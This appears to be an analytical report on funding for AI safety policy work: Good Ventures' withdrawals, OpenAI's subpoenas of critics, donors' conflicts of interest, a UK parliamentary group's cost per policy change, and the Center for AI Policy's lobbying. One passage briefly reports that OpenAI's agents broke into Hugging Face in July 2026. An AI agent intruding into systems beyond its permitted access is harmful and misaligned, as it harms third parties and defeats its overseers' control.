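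FTX also hurt donors who had nothing to do with it. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been a main backer of Carrick Flynn's campaign for Congress. Moskovitz wrote that outsiders saw him as just another follower of Bankman-Fried's worldview, even though the two had separate foundations.

The remedy for a reputational risk depends on who would be harmed. If the three accident-reporting campaigners might embarrass Good Ventures, another donor can fund them. If they might embarrass AI safety researchers, changing the donor won't help much, because critics tend to treat the whole field as one network. If Republican offices would refuse to meet the campaigners because of their link to Good Ventures, the campaigners need either different donors or a way to keep the funding secret.

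### What Good Ventures stopped funding

Good Ventures announced in 2024 that it would stop funding a handful of "sub-causes", which made up less than 5% of its yearly grants and less than 10% of any one focus area. It said the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work. It didn't publish a full list, but forum users who knew about some of the cuts named work on wild animals, on invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and on digital minds, meaning the question of whether AI systems could matter morally. Oliver Habryka's organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong, could no longer get grants either.

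In the forum discussion, Moskovitz objected when people reduced his reasons to public relations. He called "PR risk" "an unnecessarily narrow mental frame" and said that energy, attention and political influence were scarcer than money. Every area he funded took some of his energy, and he minded this more when he wasn't convinced by the work. Even work he believed in could be stressful, and he gave the example of "anxiety about potential retribution from our national political work". He wrote of the community around LessWrong that he didn't "want to be responsible for that community anymore", even if funding it seemed to do good on balance.

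Reputation was still part of the decision. Moskovitz worried that research on digital minds would make people think AI safety was about conscious machines, as in the *Terminator* films, when AI could cause a catastrophe in many other ways. He thought the research was worth doing and hoped another donor would fund it and explain it. One commenter pointed out that nearly all the recent bad press about effective altruism concerned things Good Ventures would keep funding. Moskovitz accepted that much negative attention would remain, but thought doing fewer things would reduce it.

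Habryka went further in the podcast episode *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, claiming that Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. He said Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions, so they could fund only projects whose reputational risk was obviously low. The hosts warned that the episode was one-sided, and Habryka had lost funding in the change. But in the forum discussion, Moskovitz had accepted Habryka's impression that his decisions were having a chilling effect, and said he hadn't meant them to. Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, wrote that he and his staff would face "somewhat more constraints".

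If Habryka is right, poor communication could make a donor's staff much more cautious than the donor is. Suppose staff find 100 good policy proposals. The donor would object to 10, and staff are unsure about another 30 that he would in fact accept. If they can ask him, they fund 90 proposals, but if they can't ask and drop anything doubtful, they fund only 60. Proposals from new policy groups are especially likely to be among the doubtful 30, because nobody knows yet what those groups will say in public.

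Moskovitz once suggested avoiding the problem by giving money to an independent body that would choose its own grants. His team told him it was naive to think critics would accept this as an excuse. The Boudin case suggests they were right, since the couple got the blame for something a grantee later did with other money.

Some of the withdrawals affected AI policy directly. In January 2025, Todd estimated in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* that Good Ventures provided more than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety. Todd, who had just helped the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) choose grants, also reported that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks. The category was Todd's, and Good Ventures had not announced it. In another forum thread, *Has your organisation lost funding*, users argued about how strictly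 Good Ventures excluded right-leaning work. One did not object to it refusing some of this work where the ideas seemed bad.

Whatever the reason, the timing was bad, because Republicans took control of the White House and both chambers of Congress that month, and the think tanks they trusted were well placed to reach them. Open Philanthropy has said that in a single year it moved tens of millions of dollars from other donors into work on catastrophic risks, including some to groups that Good Ventures had stopped funding. In October 2025, Good Ventures became open to funding work on digital minds again, and to funding a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work case by case. Open Philanthropy didn't consider this a huge change, because it already had other donors for such work. But a think tank that had relied on Good Ventures for most of its budget could have had to close after a year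 without that money.

### Subpoenas, memos and the charge of regulatory capture

In 2025, donors and the groups they funded came under pressure from government and industry. In May, the House of Representatives passed a tax bill that would have raised the tax on the largest private foundations' investment income from 1.39% to 10%. The increase was not specific to AI, and the Senate dropped it.

OpenAI asked small AI groups about their donors more directly. In a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, a co-founder who now ran a competitor, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). One was the Midas Project, a tiny watchdog group founded by Tyler Johnston. OpenAI wanted to know all of the group's funding sources, including when each donor gave and how much, according to The Verge's *These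 nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*.

OpenAI's Jason Kwon said the subpoenas were meant to uncover conflicts of interest or ties to competitors, and that one recipient, Encode, had sided with Musk early in the case. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* also reports his statement that OpenAI was not suing Encode. Johnston replied that the Midas Project had never spoken to Musk or taken his money, and would have said so if OpenAI had asked. *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics* reports Johnston's claim that insurers refused to cover the group because of news about the subpoena. A group can apparently be harmed by suspected ties to a donor who never funded it.

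Also in October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, which means shaping an industry's rules to protect certain companies from competitors. Anthropic's critics say it exaggerates the dangers of AI to get rules that smaller companies can't afford to follow.

Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that senior officials began attacking effective altruism by name in September 2026. The heads of several AI companies had just called for slower development. The Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, called the movement's ideology "dangerous". Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, sees this as an attempt to discredit wider public anxiety about AI before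 it leads to laws. Officials might also believe what many of them say, that a slowdown would help China.

A week later, a memo by one of Trump's political advisers was circulating in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*, report that the adviser placed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at the foundation of effective altruism and accused the movement of putting "shrimp over families". Amodei has said in interviews that he isn't a member, and Forlini traces the movement to two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill. The shrimp accusation shows that Moskovitz had reason to worry about unusual causes harming AI safety work, although Good Ventures had stopped funding shrimp welfare by then.

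Other critics include a Democratic donor with money in an AI company, who told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were crazy and dangerous. When Anthropic's shares began trading, Shultz (2026) objected in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* to the wealth that effective altruists on its staff were about to gain. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), in the student newspaper *The Stanford Review*, alleged a premeditated effort by philanthropies, advocacy groups and political committees to win support for a government-mandated slowdown.

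Shared donors make it easier for groups to work together. But the safety side's bipartisan and partisan super PACs didn't act in 2026 as if they had a single plan, and Guardrails Alliance annoyed some Democrats by opposing members of their party.

### Whether donors pulled back

The attacks seem to have changed how people describe themselves more than how much they give. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, had already said in 2025 that she didn't identify with the term "effective altruism". According to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* (2026), Berger said in September 2026 that the name had "a lot of baggage" but defended the goal behind it.

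Curi (2026) reported in *AI safety money floods into political races* that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the 2026 elections by mid-October. Some gave because of political pressure. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and belongs to New York's effective altruism community, said he started giving after seeing the AI industry's Leading the Future network raise money and take sides in races. He didn't want politicians to stay silent for fear of a rich opponent. The clearest withdrawal was on the industry's side, where OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, cancelled a second $25 million gift to Leading the Future, partly because OpenAI's staff revolted.

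The $48 million covers the whole election cycle, so donors may have spent much of it before the attacks in September. It is also weak evidence of what large foundations will do, since they can't pay for election campaigns. Good Ventures planned to keep increasing its total giving in 2024 even as it stopped funding several kinds of work. A foundation could do the same now, giving more to AI safety overall while quietly avoiding the most controversial policy groups.

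### Donors with shares in AI companies

The charge of regulatory capture is harder to dismiss when a donor owns part of an AI company. Moskovitz and Tuna moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*. Bass (2026), a critic writing on X, claimed that Good Ventures held the stake and that its value had passed $7.7 billion about 16 months later. That figure is unconfirmed but plausible, because Anthropic's valuation rose from about $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $1.5 trillion when it listed. If Good Ventures paid out 5% of such a stake each year, the grants would come to:

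5% × $7.7 billion = $385 million a year

This is close to the $400 million that Coefficient Giving directed to AI safety in 2025. Bass argued that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, can't judge Anthropic independently because METR's funders get richer when Anthropic does. Bass also objected that the same funders pay for journalism about the dangers of AI, and so promote both the problem and the solution.

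Bass overstated when he put METR on "Anthropic's payroll", because a foundation that owns Anthropic shares is separate from the company. Most of the money Coefficient has given away came from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune, so its grantees could probably survive if Anthropic failed. Once the shares belong to a nonprofit, Moskovitz and Tuna can't spend the gains on themselves. Staff at a policy group may still hesitate to criticise a company whose success funds their field, or may find it easier to criticise OpenAI.

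Coefficient also has personal ties to AI companies. Fortune (2025) reported that Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy with Moskovitz and Tuna, sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021 and later joined Anthropic. He is married to Daniela Amodei. Smith calls Coefficient a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expects it to be one of two main channels for the new AI money. TNW quoted Berger as replying, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

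The other main channel is the OpenAI Foundation, where the conflict is plainer. The foundation shares all but one of its board members with OpenAI's business, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*. A small group that wanted stricter rules for OpenAI could hardly count on the foundation's support.

One AI company's backers can also end up funding scrutiny of another. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research to investigate. Redwood's main funder, Coefficient, had given it a large grant and had ties to Anthropic, whose biggest competitor was OpenAI. OpenAI presumably wasn't very worried about bias, since it chose Redwood. Berger defended the arrangement by arguing that governments move slowly and companies shouldn't regulate themselves.

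Whether a donor's conflict of interest distorts policy depends on the rule in question. Suppose that every AI developer had to spend $2 million a year on accident reports. Anthropic could easily afford this, but a start-up with $5 million might close, so a donor with Anthropic shares could gain from the rule. If the rule applied only to the largest developers, as California's SB 53 mostly does, start-ups would avoid the cost, and the accusation of regulatory capture would be much weaker. A pause in training the most powerful systems would probably hurt Anthropic badly, so a donor with Anthropic shares who funded a campaign for one would be acting against their own financial interest.

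Some advocates think donors' ties to AI companies have made them too cautious about regulation. A commenter on the Politico article cited Holly Elmore, who advocates a pause and had written that many effective altruist institutions didn't want to fund public campaigns for one because they could lose influence. Bass and Elmore describe opposite biases, which can't both be true of the same policy, but a donor could favour moderate rules and avoid strict ones. A check for bias should therefore cover the proposals a donor leaves unfunded as well as the ones it supports.

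### Private wealth and public policy

Voters didn't elect Moskovitz or Jaan Tallinn, SFF's main backer, and can't remove them. This objection would apply even to a donor with no AI shares. When donors pay for staff in congressional offices, their views on which AI risks matter get more attention than those of people who can't afford to do the same. Bordelon raised the worry that the fellows' focus on catastrophe might crowd out other concerns. The public also bears part of the cost of gifts to charities through tax deductions. Donors who fund work for future generations choose who represents them, and future generations can't object to that choice.

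The most common defence of safety donors' political spending is that the AI industry spends far more on lobbying. If safety donors stopped, legislators would mostly hear from companies, not from ordinary voters. This is a good reason for one side not to withdraw alone, but someone who dislikes private money in politics could want limits on both. The argument also offers little to people mainly concerned about discrimination or lost jobs, who may have less money than either side.

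Defenders also point out that grantees have their own opinions. Habryka, whose organisation Lightcone had received Open Philanthropy's money, told Moskovitz publicly that the couple's giving as a whole was bad for the world. Lightcone had by then lost its access to Good Ventures' grants. Moskovitz gave reasons other than criticism for this, but a small group with one big funder might still decide to keep its criticism private. Grantees' independence is more convincing if they could survive losing any one donor.

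Moskovitz said he too hoped more donors would share the cost and the responsibility, and he offered to leave Open Philanthropy's board if that would help. The stock market listings should produce many more donors, but a lot of them will have made their money at the same one or two companies.

Public opinion gives safety advocates a better defence. Most American voters want more regulation of AI, so a group asking for more safeguards isn't opposing the majority, although that doesn't give it a mandate for a particular bill.

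### What secrecy protects and what it costs

Disclosure would let legislators judge how much a donor's interests matter, but policy groups often ask funders to keep their grants private. A Republican aide might stop taking calls from a group funded by a large Democratic donor, and a think tank in another country might appear to serve American interests if it had an American donor. The subpoenas gave private donors another reason to stay anonymous, since even a gift to a tiny watchdog could draw them into someone else's lawsuit.

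Donors also keep quiet to save time. Moskovitz wrote that he would "choose to be less legible" rather than explain particular decisions, because every detail gave people something more to attack. He was mainly referring to effective altruists who wanted to argue about where he drew the line, not to hostile journalists.

Silence about funding has made suspicion worse, because outsiders cannot tell whether a group is hiding its donors for harmless reasons or hiding a competitor's money. OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary accused the company's critics of dodging the question of who was really funding them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. After the Politico article, Fortune (2023) described Open Philanthropy as "covertly wielding influence across Washington".

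Secrecy can also keep money from groups that need it. When Good Ventures announced its withdrawals, Berger's post named only one of the abandoned areas, digital minds. Forum users asked for the full list so that other donors could fill the gaps. Donors who might have helped Republican-leaning think tanks had to learn about the cuts through private contacts or, months later, from Todd.

A policy group can disclose its funding without publishing everything. The accident-reporting campaigners could name every donor who gave more than $10,000, with the amounts, and publish a rule against taking money from AI companies, while keeping their meetings with congressional offices private. These disclosures wouldn't prevent a subpoena, but they would answer O'Leary's question in advance. If Good Ventures were a donor, the campaigners would also need to mention its reported Anthropic shares, particularly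 when asking Congress for a rule that Anthropic supports.

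## The UK parliamentary group for future generations

British parliamentary groups must disclose who pays for their staff, so their donors have less privacy than donors to a Washington think tank. Sam Hilton's 2019 grant from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) went to the All-Party Parliamentary Group (APPG) for Future Generations. The group had fewer than two full-time staff, who claimed credit for three policy changes in just over two years, at a cost of about £35,000 per change. Hilton, who ran the group for most of that time, has since lowered several of the scores behind that claim.

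### How a parliamentary group works

An APPG is an informal group of MPs and peers from different parties who share an interest, such as a country, a disease or a sport. Any member of either House who isn't in the government may join. Registration lets a group call itself parliamentary, use an official badge and book rooms in Parliament, according to *All-Party Parliamentary Groups* (2023), a report by the House of Commons Committee on Standards, which proposed the current rules. But registration gives the group no powers, and ministers can ignore its reports. Select committees, by contrast, are official bodies that can call for witnesses and documents, and the government normally replies to their reports.

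MPs rarely have time to run a group themselves, so outside staff, called the secretariat, usually find speakers, write reports and keep the membership list. Charities, companies or private donors pay for this. Parallel Parliament's *All Party Parliamentary Groups*, a copy of the official register from about February 2026, shows that the amounts vary widely. A group on fair taxation and corruption had received at least £184,501 of help in kind over the previous year, and one on assistive technology at least £120,001. Many others had no outside benefits on record.

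Secretariats also help individual members. The future generations group's staff wrote speaking notes for Wera Hobhouse, a Liberal Democrat MP, and newspaper articles for other members. This gives free help to MPs who want to raise pandemics in a debate but have no researcher on the subject, and it gets the donor's subject raised in Parliament.

### The rules on outside money

All-party parliamentary groups (APPGs) have had to register their officers and benefits since 1985, according to the Institute for Government. The Committee on Standards still feared that they could become "the next great parliamentary scandal", with companies in effect buying access to politicians. There were so many groups that officials struggled to monitor them, and some might exist only because a company had lobbied for them. The committee also thought hostile foreign states had probably already used groups to gain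 influence. One organisation, in consultation responses published by the Registrar of Consultant Lobbyists (2022), described a secretariat that had tried to sell sponsorship of APPGs to outside funders.

The committee didn't want to abolish the groups, which it considered a valuable part of Parliament's work, and it found little support for banning outside secretariats. It proposed lighter rules for groups without outside money and stricter ones for the rest. Hansard's *All-party Parliamentary Groups* (2023) records the July debate on the new rules, which began to take effect that October. The main differences are:

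| | Every group | Groups with over £1,500 of outside benefits in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Officers | Four, including at least one from the governing party and one from the main opposition party | All four share liability for following the extra rules |
| Annual meeting | At least five MPs or peers present | At least eight present, with an outside MP in the chair |
| Reporting | A yearly statement of income and spending | Also an annual report and a statement on checks for foreign government money |

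Every group needs at least 20 members, and an MP may be an officer of at most six groups. A group with an outside secretariat must register who provides it and who pays for it. A lobbying consultancy that runs a group's secretariat must disclose its clients. The secretariat may not hold the group's money.

Foreign governments may not provide or fund a secretariat, but foreign charities and individuals may. An MP asked in May 2026 whether lobbyists who run secretariats could take overseas money, and the answer in Parallel Parliament's *All-party Parliamentary Groups* (2026) quoted only the ban on foreign governments. An American funder such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) could therefore pay for a secretariat, as long as the group registered the money.

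Some influence remains hard to see. Groups don't have to register benefits of £1,500 or less, and mySociety, a British transparency charity, found donors below that threshold whose names had not been public. The committee's draft rules would have made groups advertise any meeting with an outside speaker. According to a ministerial-style written answer in Parallel Parliament's *All-party Parliamentary Groups* (2025), they now have to advertise only general meetings and those where members vote or take a decision, so a company can still brief MPs without public notice.

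The new rules also seem to have driven out many groups. In April 2024, Byline Times published *Nearly 300 Parliamentary Lobby Groups Disappear After New Rules on Foreign Funding*. Groups have to form again after a general election. PoliticsHome counted 138 in October 2024, three months after that year's election, compared with 355 about two months after the 2019 election. Numbers had recovered to 450 by March 2025, according to The Bench Report's *UK Parliament*, a podcast that summarises parliamentary briefings. The British Liver Trust, a small charity, told PoliticsHome that it had become harder to find enough officers. Sharing liability for a donor-funded group probably makes MPs more reluctant to volunteer as officers.

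### From student project to paid secretariat

Cambridge students set up the All-Party Parliamentary Group (APPG) for Future Generations in October 2017 with help from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a university institute that studies threats to humanity. The idea came from Cambridge research on how political systems represent people who aren't yet born. The group launched in January 2018 under Daniel Zeichner, a Labour MP, according to the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *All parties for tomorrow* (2018). The astronomer Martin Rees, a peer and co-founder of CSER, supported the secretariat.

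Students and volunteers ran the group until March 2019, when Hilton and Caroline Baylon took over with about £30,000. Hilton had worked in the civil service and for effective altruist nonprofits, and Baylon had a background in defence and think tanks. Natasha Brian joined them in 2020. Membership grew from 23 MPs and peers to 108 by June 2021, including 38 from Labour and 29 from the Conservatives.

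By June 2022, the group had received over $250,000 from SFF and over $60,000 from EA Funds, which ran the LTFF. The LTFF would fund only the group's existing work, apparently because it considered new activities riskier. Founders Pledge's *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations* recommended the group to donors, but the recommendation doesn't establish how much they gave.

These grants came to at least $310,000, or about £240,000 at $1.30 to the pound. The secretariat spent much less in its early years. Brian and Hilton's *APPG for Future Generations Impact report* (2021) puts the cost of the 13 months to June 2021 at £63,500, which paid for the equivalent of 1.7 full-time staff. If each of the three claimed changes cost £35,000, the secretariat had spent about £105,000 since March 2019. That would leave over half of the grant money for later work or for research outside the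 group's normal budget, some of which SFF funded separately.

In January 2021 Hilton tried to raise enough money to expand the group, mostly for policy research, and failed. The next month Hilton took another job and cut back to one day a week at the group. Yet an outside reviewer from the effective altruism community had called the group "very inexpensive" and would have put it at the top of the list for funding if it had someone to hire.

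The reviewer's figure of roughly $40,000 for 2020 looks too low. At the salaries in the impact report, employing Hilton four days a week and Brian for eight months would have cost about £49,000 ($64,000). The group would still have been cheap, but the discrepancy suggests the reviewer hadn't checked its accounts closely.

### The three policy changes

Brian and Hilton scored each change on impact, "attribution" and "counterfactual". Impact was low, medium or high, depending on how far the change advanced the group's long-term goals. Attribution was the group's share of all the work that outsiders did to bring the change about. Counterfactual was the chance that the change wouldn't have happened without the group. If ten organisations each took a necessary step, all ten could have a counterfactual score of 100%, but their attribution scores would have to add up to 100%.

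The earliest claimed change was a House of Lords committee on how Britain assesses and plans for risks, confirmed in April 2020. Rees had called for it with the group's support. This kind of success was probably the group's most useful, because the committee had official standing, which an APPG lacks, and the government later replied to its recommendations. But a peer as prominent as Rees might have succeeded without the group, and the Covid pandemic had just made the subject urgent.

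The best evidence of the group's influence was for the government's promise, published in March 2021, to review its approach to risk assessment. Hilton had written a paper on the subject with Baylon's help, and Conservative and Labour MPs contributed forewords. In November 2020, Cabinet Office staff sent an email promising a review. A deputy national security adviser later wrote to thank Hilton and said the work had contributed to the government's wider review of security policy. Brian and Hilton put attribution at 85% and counterfactual impact at 67%, because they had succeeded so easily, which suggested that officials might already have been planning something similar.

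They also cited the paper's launch event, but it took place in February 2021, three months after the email, so it can't have prompted the original promise. They report in one place that over 32 parliamentarians attended, but their detailed list has 32 people in total, made up of 23 parliamentarians and nine officials and parliamentary staff. Founders Pledge repeated this small mistake when it recommended the group, giving the figure as 32 parliamentarians.

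In Scotland, the staff helped Philippa Whitford, a Scottish National Party (SNP) MP, draft a resolution for a future generations law. The party's conference passed it in November 2020, and its manifesto for the 2021 Scottish election promised a bill requiring public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. Brian and Hilton gave the group 95% for both attribution and counterfactual impact.

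The group's own account makes it hard to believe that it deserves 95% of the credit. The manifesto changed the bill's title from "Current and Future Generations" to "Sustainable Development", which the group thought was largely because other charities preferred that language. Charities with enough influence to rename the bill had probably done more than 5% of the work. The group did bring several of these charities together to support Whitford, so it may still have been necessary.

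### Testing the £35,000 figure

During the 2022 argument about LTFF policy grants, Hilton said the group seemed to produce a policy change every nine months for £35,000. The three changes took about 28 months, so the arithmetic was reasonable. But they were a new committee, a promise of a review and a party's manifesto commitment, none of which was yet a law or a new way of managing risk.

In December 2025, Hilton, again posting as weeatquince (2025), in *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective*, checked what had followed and combined the Lords committee with the risk review:

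| | Risk committee and review | Scottish plans |
|---|---|---|
| Impact, 2021 | High (review only) | Medium |
| Impact, 2025 | Medium, with some doubt | Low |
| Attribution, 2021 | 85% (review only) | 95% |
| Attribution, 2025 | 50% | 45% |
| Counterfactual, both years | 67% | 95% |

The government's risk assessment had improved noticeably. It covered some risks over five years instead of two and seemed to rely less on misleading worst-case scenarios, as the group's paper had recommended. Hilton found little progress on who was accountable for managing risks and no public change in the spending rules. The published list of national risks still left out some very unlikely disasters and catastrophic risks from AI, although the government was funding AI safety research. Other organisations, including the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, had done much of the work to get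 the recommendations adopted.

Scotland had no future generations commissioner. The government had consulted on the promised bill and proposed changes to its national goals. An opposition member had introduced a separate bill, which Hilton thought unlikely to pass before the 2026 Scottish election. Hilton lowered the attribution score because others had kept campaigning, but left the counterfactual score at 95%. That now seems too high, since people who cared enough to continue the campaign might also have started one.

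The revised scores give several possible costs for a change:

£105,000 ÷ 2 changes = £52,500

£105,000 ÷ (0.67 + 0.95) ≈ £65,000 per change that wouldn't have happened otherwise

£105,000 ÷ (0.50 + 0.45) ≈ £111,000 per change's worth of outside work

These figures leave out what other organisations spent. Low pay also kept the costs down, since Hilton's full-time salary would have been £35,000 and Brian's was £32,000. If pay had been twice as high, each of the two changes claimed for 2020–21 would have cost about £62,000 instead of £32,000.

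Even £111,000 would be a good price for a change that made a catastrophe noticeably less likely. The value of the changes is more uncertain than their cost. Nobody has estimated how much a somewhat better risk assessment reduces the chance of a catastrophe, and the reduction depends on whether ministers act on the assessment.

The feedback in the impact report doesn't settle this. Everyone who answered a survey said the group had helped their work, but the secretariat chose whom to ask and, judging by the percentages, only 11 people replied. A commenter from CSER also praised the group's advice, but CSER had supported the secretariat, and Hilton and Baylon were research affiliates there.

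Brian and Hilton warned that the group's results might return to a more normal level, and they did. Between July 2021 and January 2024, while it still had a secretariat, the group claimed one more policy change, the creation of a cross-party group on long-term planning in Ukraine's parliament. At a rate of one change every nine months, it would have had at least three. Hilton deserves credit for publishing lower scores after leaving the project. Few policy groups check their claims after five years, and Hilton thinks funders should require them to.

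### Lord Bird's bill and its Welsh model

The group's biggest campaign failed. Its co-chair, Lord Bird, who founded the *Big Issue* magazine, wanted a British version of a 2015 Welsh law that makes public bodies consider future generations and creates a commissioner to speak for them. His Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill would also have required an assessment of how changes in policy, tax or public spending would affect future people, and made some companies report on their own effects.

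Ministers said in March 2020 that they couldn't support the bill as it stood. The secretariat helped redraft it to appeal to the Conservative majority and introduced the campaign to Simon Fell, a Conservative MP who took a version to the Commons. In January 2021, 66 MPs from eight parties attended sessions where young campaigners asked for their support. Bird's new version came first in the Lords ballot for private members' bills that May, and only three peers spoke against it in debate. Neither version became law, as private members' bills rarely do without the government's help.

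Brian and Hilton wrote that the APPG was "not a lobby group" because it gave impartial support to parliamentarians. Helping to draft a bill and organising meetings where people ask MPs to back it is lobbying in the ordinary sense of the word.

The campaign for future generations laws in Westminster and Scotland took about a quarter of staff time in 2020–21, twice as much as the paper on risk management. Brian and Hilton concluded that the group should spend less effort on the British bill in its existing form and look for smaller changes in the same direction. If Larks and John_Myers were right about the bill's dangers, it was better that it did not pass. By 2025 Hilton also thought that work on particular risks might have done more good than trying to improve government in general.

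### How the group closed and came back

Brian resigned in March 2022, and Baylon became the full-time secretariat late that year. The group moved towards her interests in defence, Ukraine and planning for different possible futures. Hilton later wrote that effective altruist funders may for a while have funded work that didn't closely match their aims, and that they should have had a clearer warning. Donors who choose a small group because of its director need to review that choice when the director changes.

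Baylon also had plans closer to the funders' interests. According to Founders Pledge, new money could have paid for research on the risks of large language models and autonomous weapons. The group hoped that parties would include the recommendations from its inquiry into long-term policymaking in their manifestos before the 2024 election.

In early 2024 a family emergency took Baylon to the United States. The group didn't have enough steady funding to hire a replacement, and it lost its registration that March, at the deadline for meeting the new APPG rules. Six months of cover at Brian's old salary would have cost about £16,000. Without that cover, the group missed the election and the arrival of hundreds of new MPs. The inquiry, which had taken evidence from former heads of the civil service and a Nobel laureate in economics, remained unpublished. Giving What We Can redirected some donations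 meant for the group to its own Risks and Resilience Fund.

Baylon began rebuilding the group in mid-2025, and by November it was registered again and holding events. In December it held one with the Ukrainian parliamentary group. Parallel Parliament's copy of the register lists four officers in early 2026 but no outside benefits in the past year, so the group apparently had no funded secretariat. In March 2026 the UK Youth Climate Coalition's *Youth Voice Report 2026* (2026) was presented to other MPs who were pursuing a related idea, a Committee of the Future in Parliament.

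### What donors get for their money

For a donor, the main attraction of an APPG is cheap access. The three accident-reporting campaigners in Washington need $300,000 a year, which would have funded the future generations group for nearly four years at its 2020–21 rate of spending. The rules also require each group to have officers from both main parties, which gives a new issue some protection from becoming partisan. A small charity could hold a cross-party meeting without an APPG, but it would find it harder to get senior officials and scientists to come.

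The group may provide less access to parliamentarians than its long membership list suggests. Of its 108 members, Brian and Hilton considered only seven MPs highly engaged, and typically 13 parliamentarians came to an event. If two or three of the keenest members lose their seats, the secretariat may have to start again. Donors can pay the group's staff but don't control the group, because its members elect the officers and MPs who disagree with a donor are free to join.

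A donor concerned about AI could also work with the existing APPG on AI, which has been on the register since March 2017. Its stated aim is to "unleash the full potential of AI" while ensuring responsible use, so it covers economic benefits as well as dangers. Its members may care more about AI than a typical member of the future generations group, but fewer may see catastrophic risk as the main issue. It had no outside benefits on record in early 2026. A donor could offer to fund briefings on AI accidents before trying to recruit 20 members and four officers for a new group.

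Donors are likely to face suspicion, especially if their money comes from shares in an AI company. Even when a group registers a donor's name and payments, people will wonder why the donor wanted MPs to hear from particular speakers. The group can address some of these doubts by inviting critics and publishing its full list of speakers. The new rules on liability give its officers a reason to insist on both.

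Judging by the future generations group's record, a modest grant to an all-party parliamentary group (APPG) seems reasonable if several members already care about the issue and the secretariat has a specific policy to propose. The group did best when it got official bodies to take up its concerns, and much worse when it tried to pass a broad new law. A donor should also pay for follow-up work and for someone to take over if the main staff member leaves. At the salaries this group paid, a part-time deputy would have cost about £16,000 a year.

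## The Center for AI Policy and why it closed

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington advocacy group, started in June 2023, tried to persuade Congress to pass strong AI safety laws, and ran out of money two years later. It had ten staff, whereas the British parliamentary group closed when one person left and it couldn't pay for a replacement. CAIP's own weaknesses probably explain why donors preferred other advocacy groups, but it could not survive being a lower priority because donors had so little money for lobbying.

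### A bill written for an emergency

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) began with four volunteers who had never worked in politics. In its launch announcement, it said it wanted the US government to have a "stop button for AI". A federal authority would monitor AI hardware, license advanced systems and be able to shut down development in an emergency. CAIP's staff openly told policymakers that they feared human extinction, which few other lobbying groups did.

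Jason Green-Lowe, a lawyer, joined as legislative director and later became executive director. He thought only Congress could overrule the largest AI companies for long enough to matter. A new president can cancel an executive order, as Donald Trump did with Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI, and federal law can override state law, but Congress rarely repeals its own laws.

The group's most important document was a model bill, the Responsible AI Act, which it published in April 2024 and revised a year later to appeal to Republicans. Under the revised bill, developers of the most advanced general-purpose systems would need private audits, and a small federal office could block a release if it found an audit inadequate. If several companies contributed to a catastrophe, each could be liable for all of the damage. The largest data centres would have to check who their customers were, and wholesalers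 that sold at least 100 specialised AI chips in a quarter would have to report the sales.

The bill would not have paused AI development. Green-Lowe found that congressional aides responded to talk of a pause with blank stares and soon ended the meeting. But from the reports on chips and data centres, the government would have known where to look if it later decided to impose a pause.

Green-Lowe didn't expect Congress to pass the bill soon. The plan was to make it familiar, so that legislators would turn to it after an AI disaster, much as Congress passed the Patriot Act after the attacks of 11 September 2001. This makes CAIP hard to judge, because after two years a group preparing well for a rare emergency can look much like one making no progress.

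### What two years of lobbying produced

The group's staff published detailed counts of their work but had much less to report about its effects:

| Activity | Reported result |
|---|---|
| 406 meetings with congressional staff | Some senior aides came back for advice |
| Eight briefings for over 150 staffers | New contacts for later meetings |
| Suggested changes to draft bills | Three offices accepted changes, but the bills didn't pass |
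| Endorsements of about a dozen bills | Three sponsors quoted CAIP in press releases |
| Fifteen proposals for the annual defence and spending bills | None |
| Endorsements of two candidates for Congress | One, Tom Kean Jr., later questioned AI companies in words similar to CAIP's |

Green-Lowe put the cost of all this at about $2 million:

$2,000,000 ÷ 406 ≈ $4,900 per meeting

This overstates the price of a meeting, because the money also paid for the model bill, 14 research papers, 70 newsletters and much else.

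Green-Lowe also wrote that CAIP met most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate about once a quarter. This seems inconsistent with the total of 406 meetings. Even if all of them had taken place in the second year, they would have allowed quarterly meetings with only about 100 people, and Congress has 535 members, most of whom have an aide who handles technology.

The wording changes that congressional offices accepted are the best evidence of CAIP's influence. They included more power for a safety office and financial independence for safety officials. Washington custom prevented CAIP from naming the offices, so outsiders can't check how much the changes mattered or whether the offices would have made them anyway.

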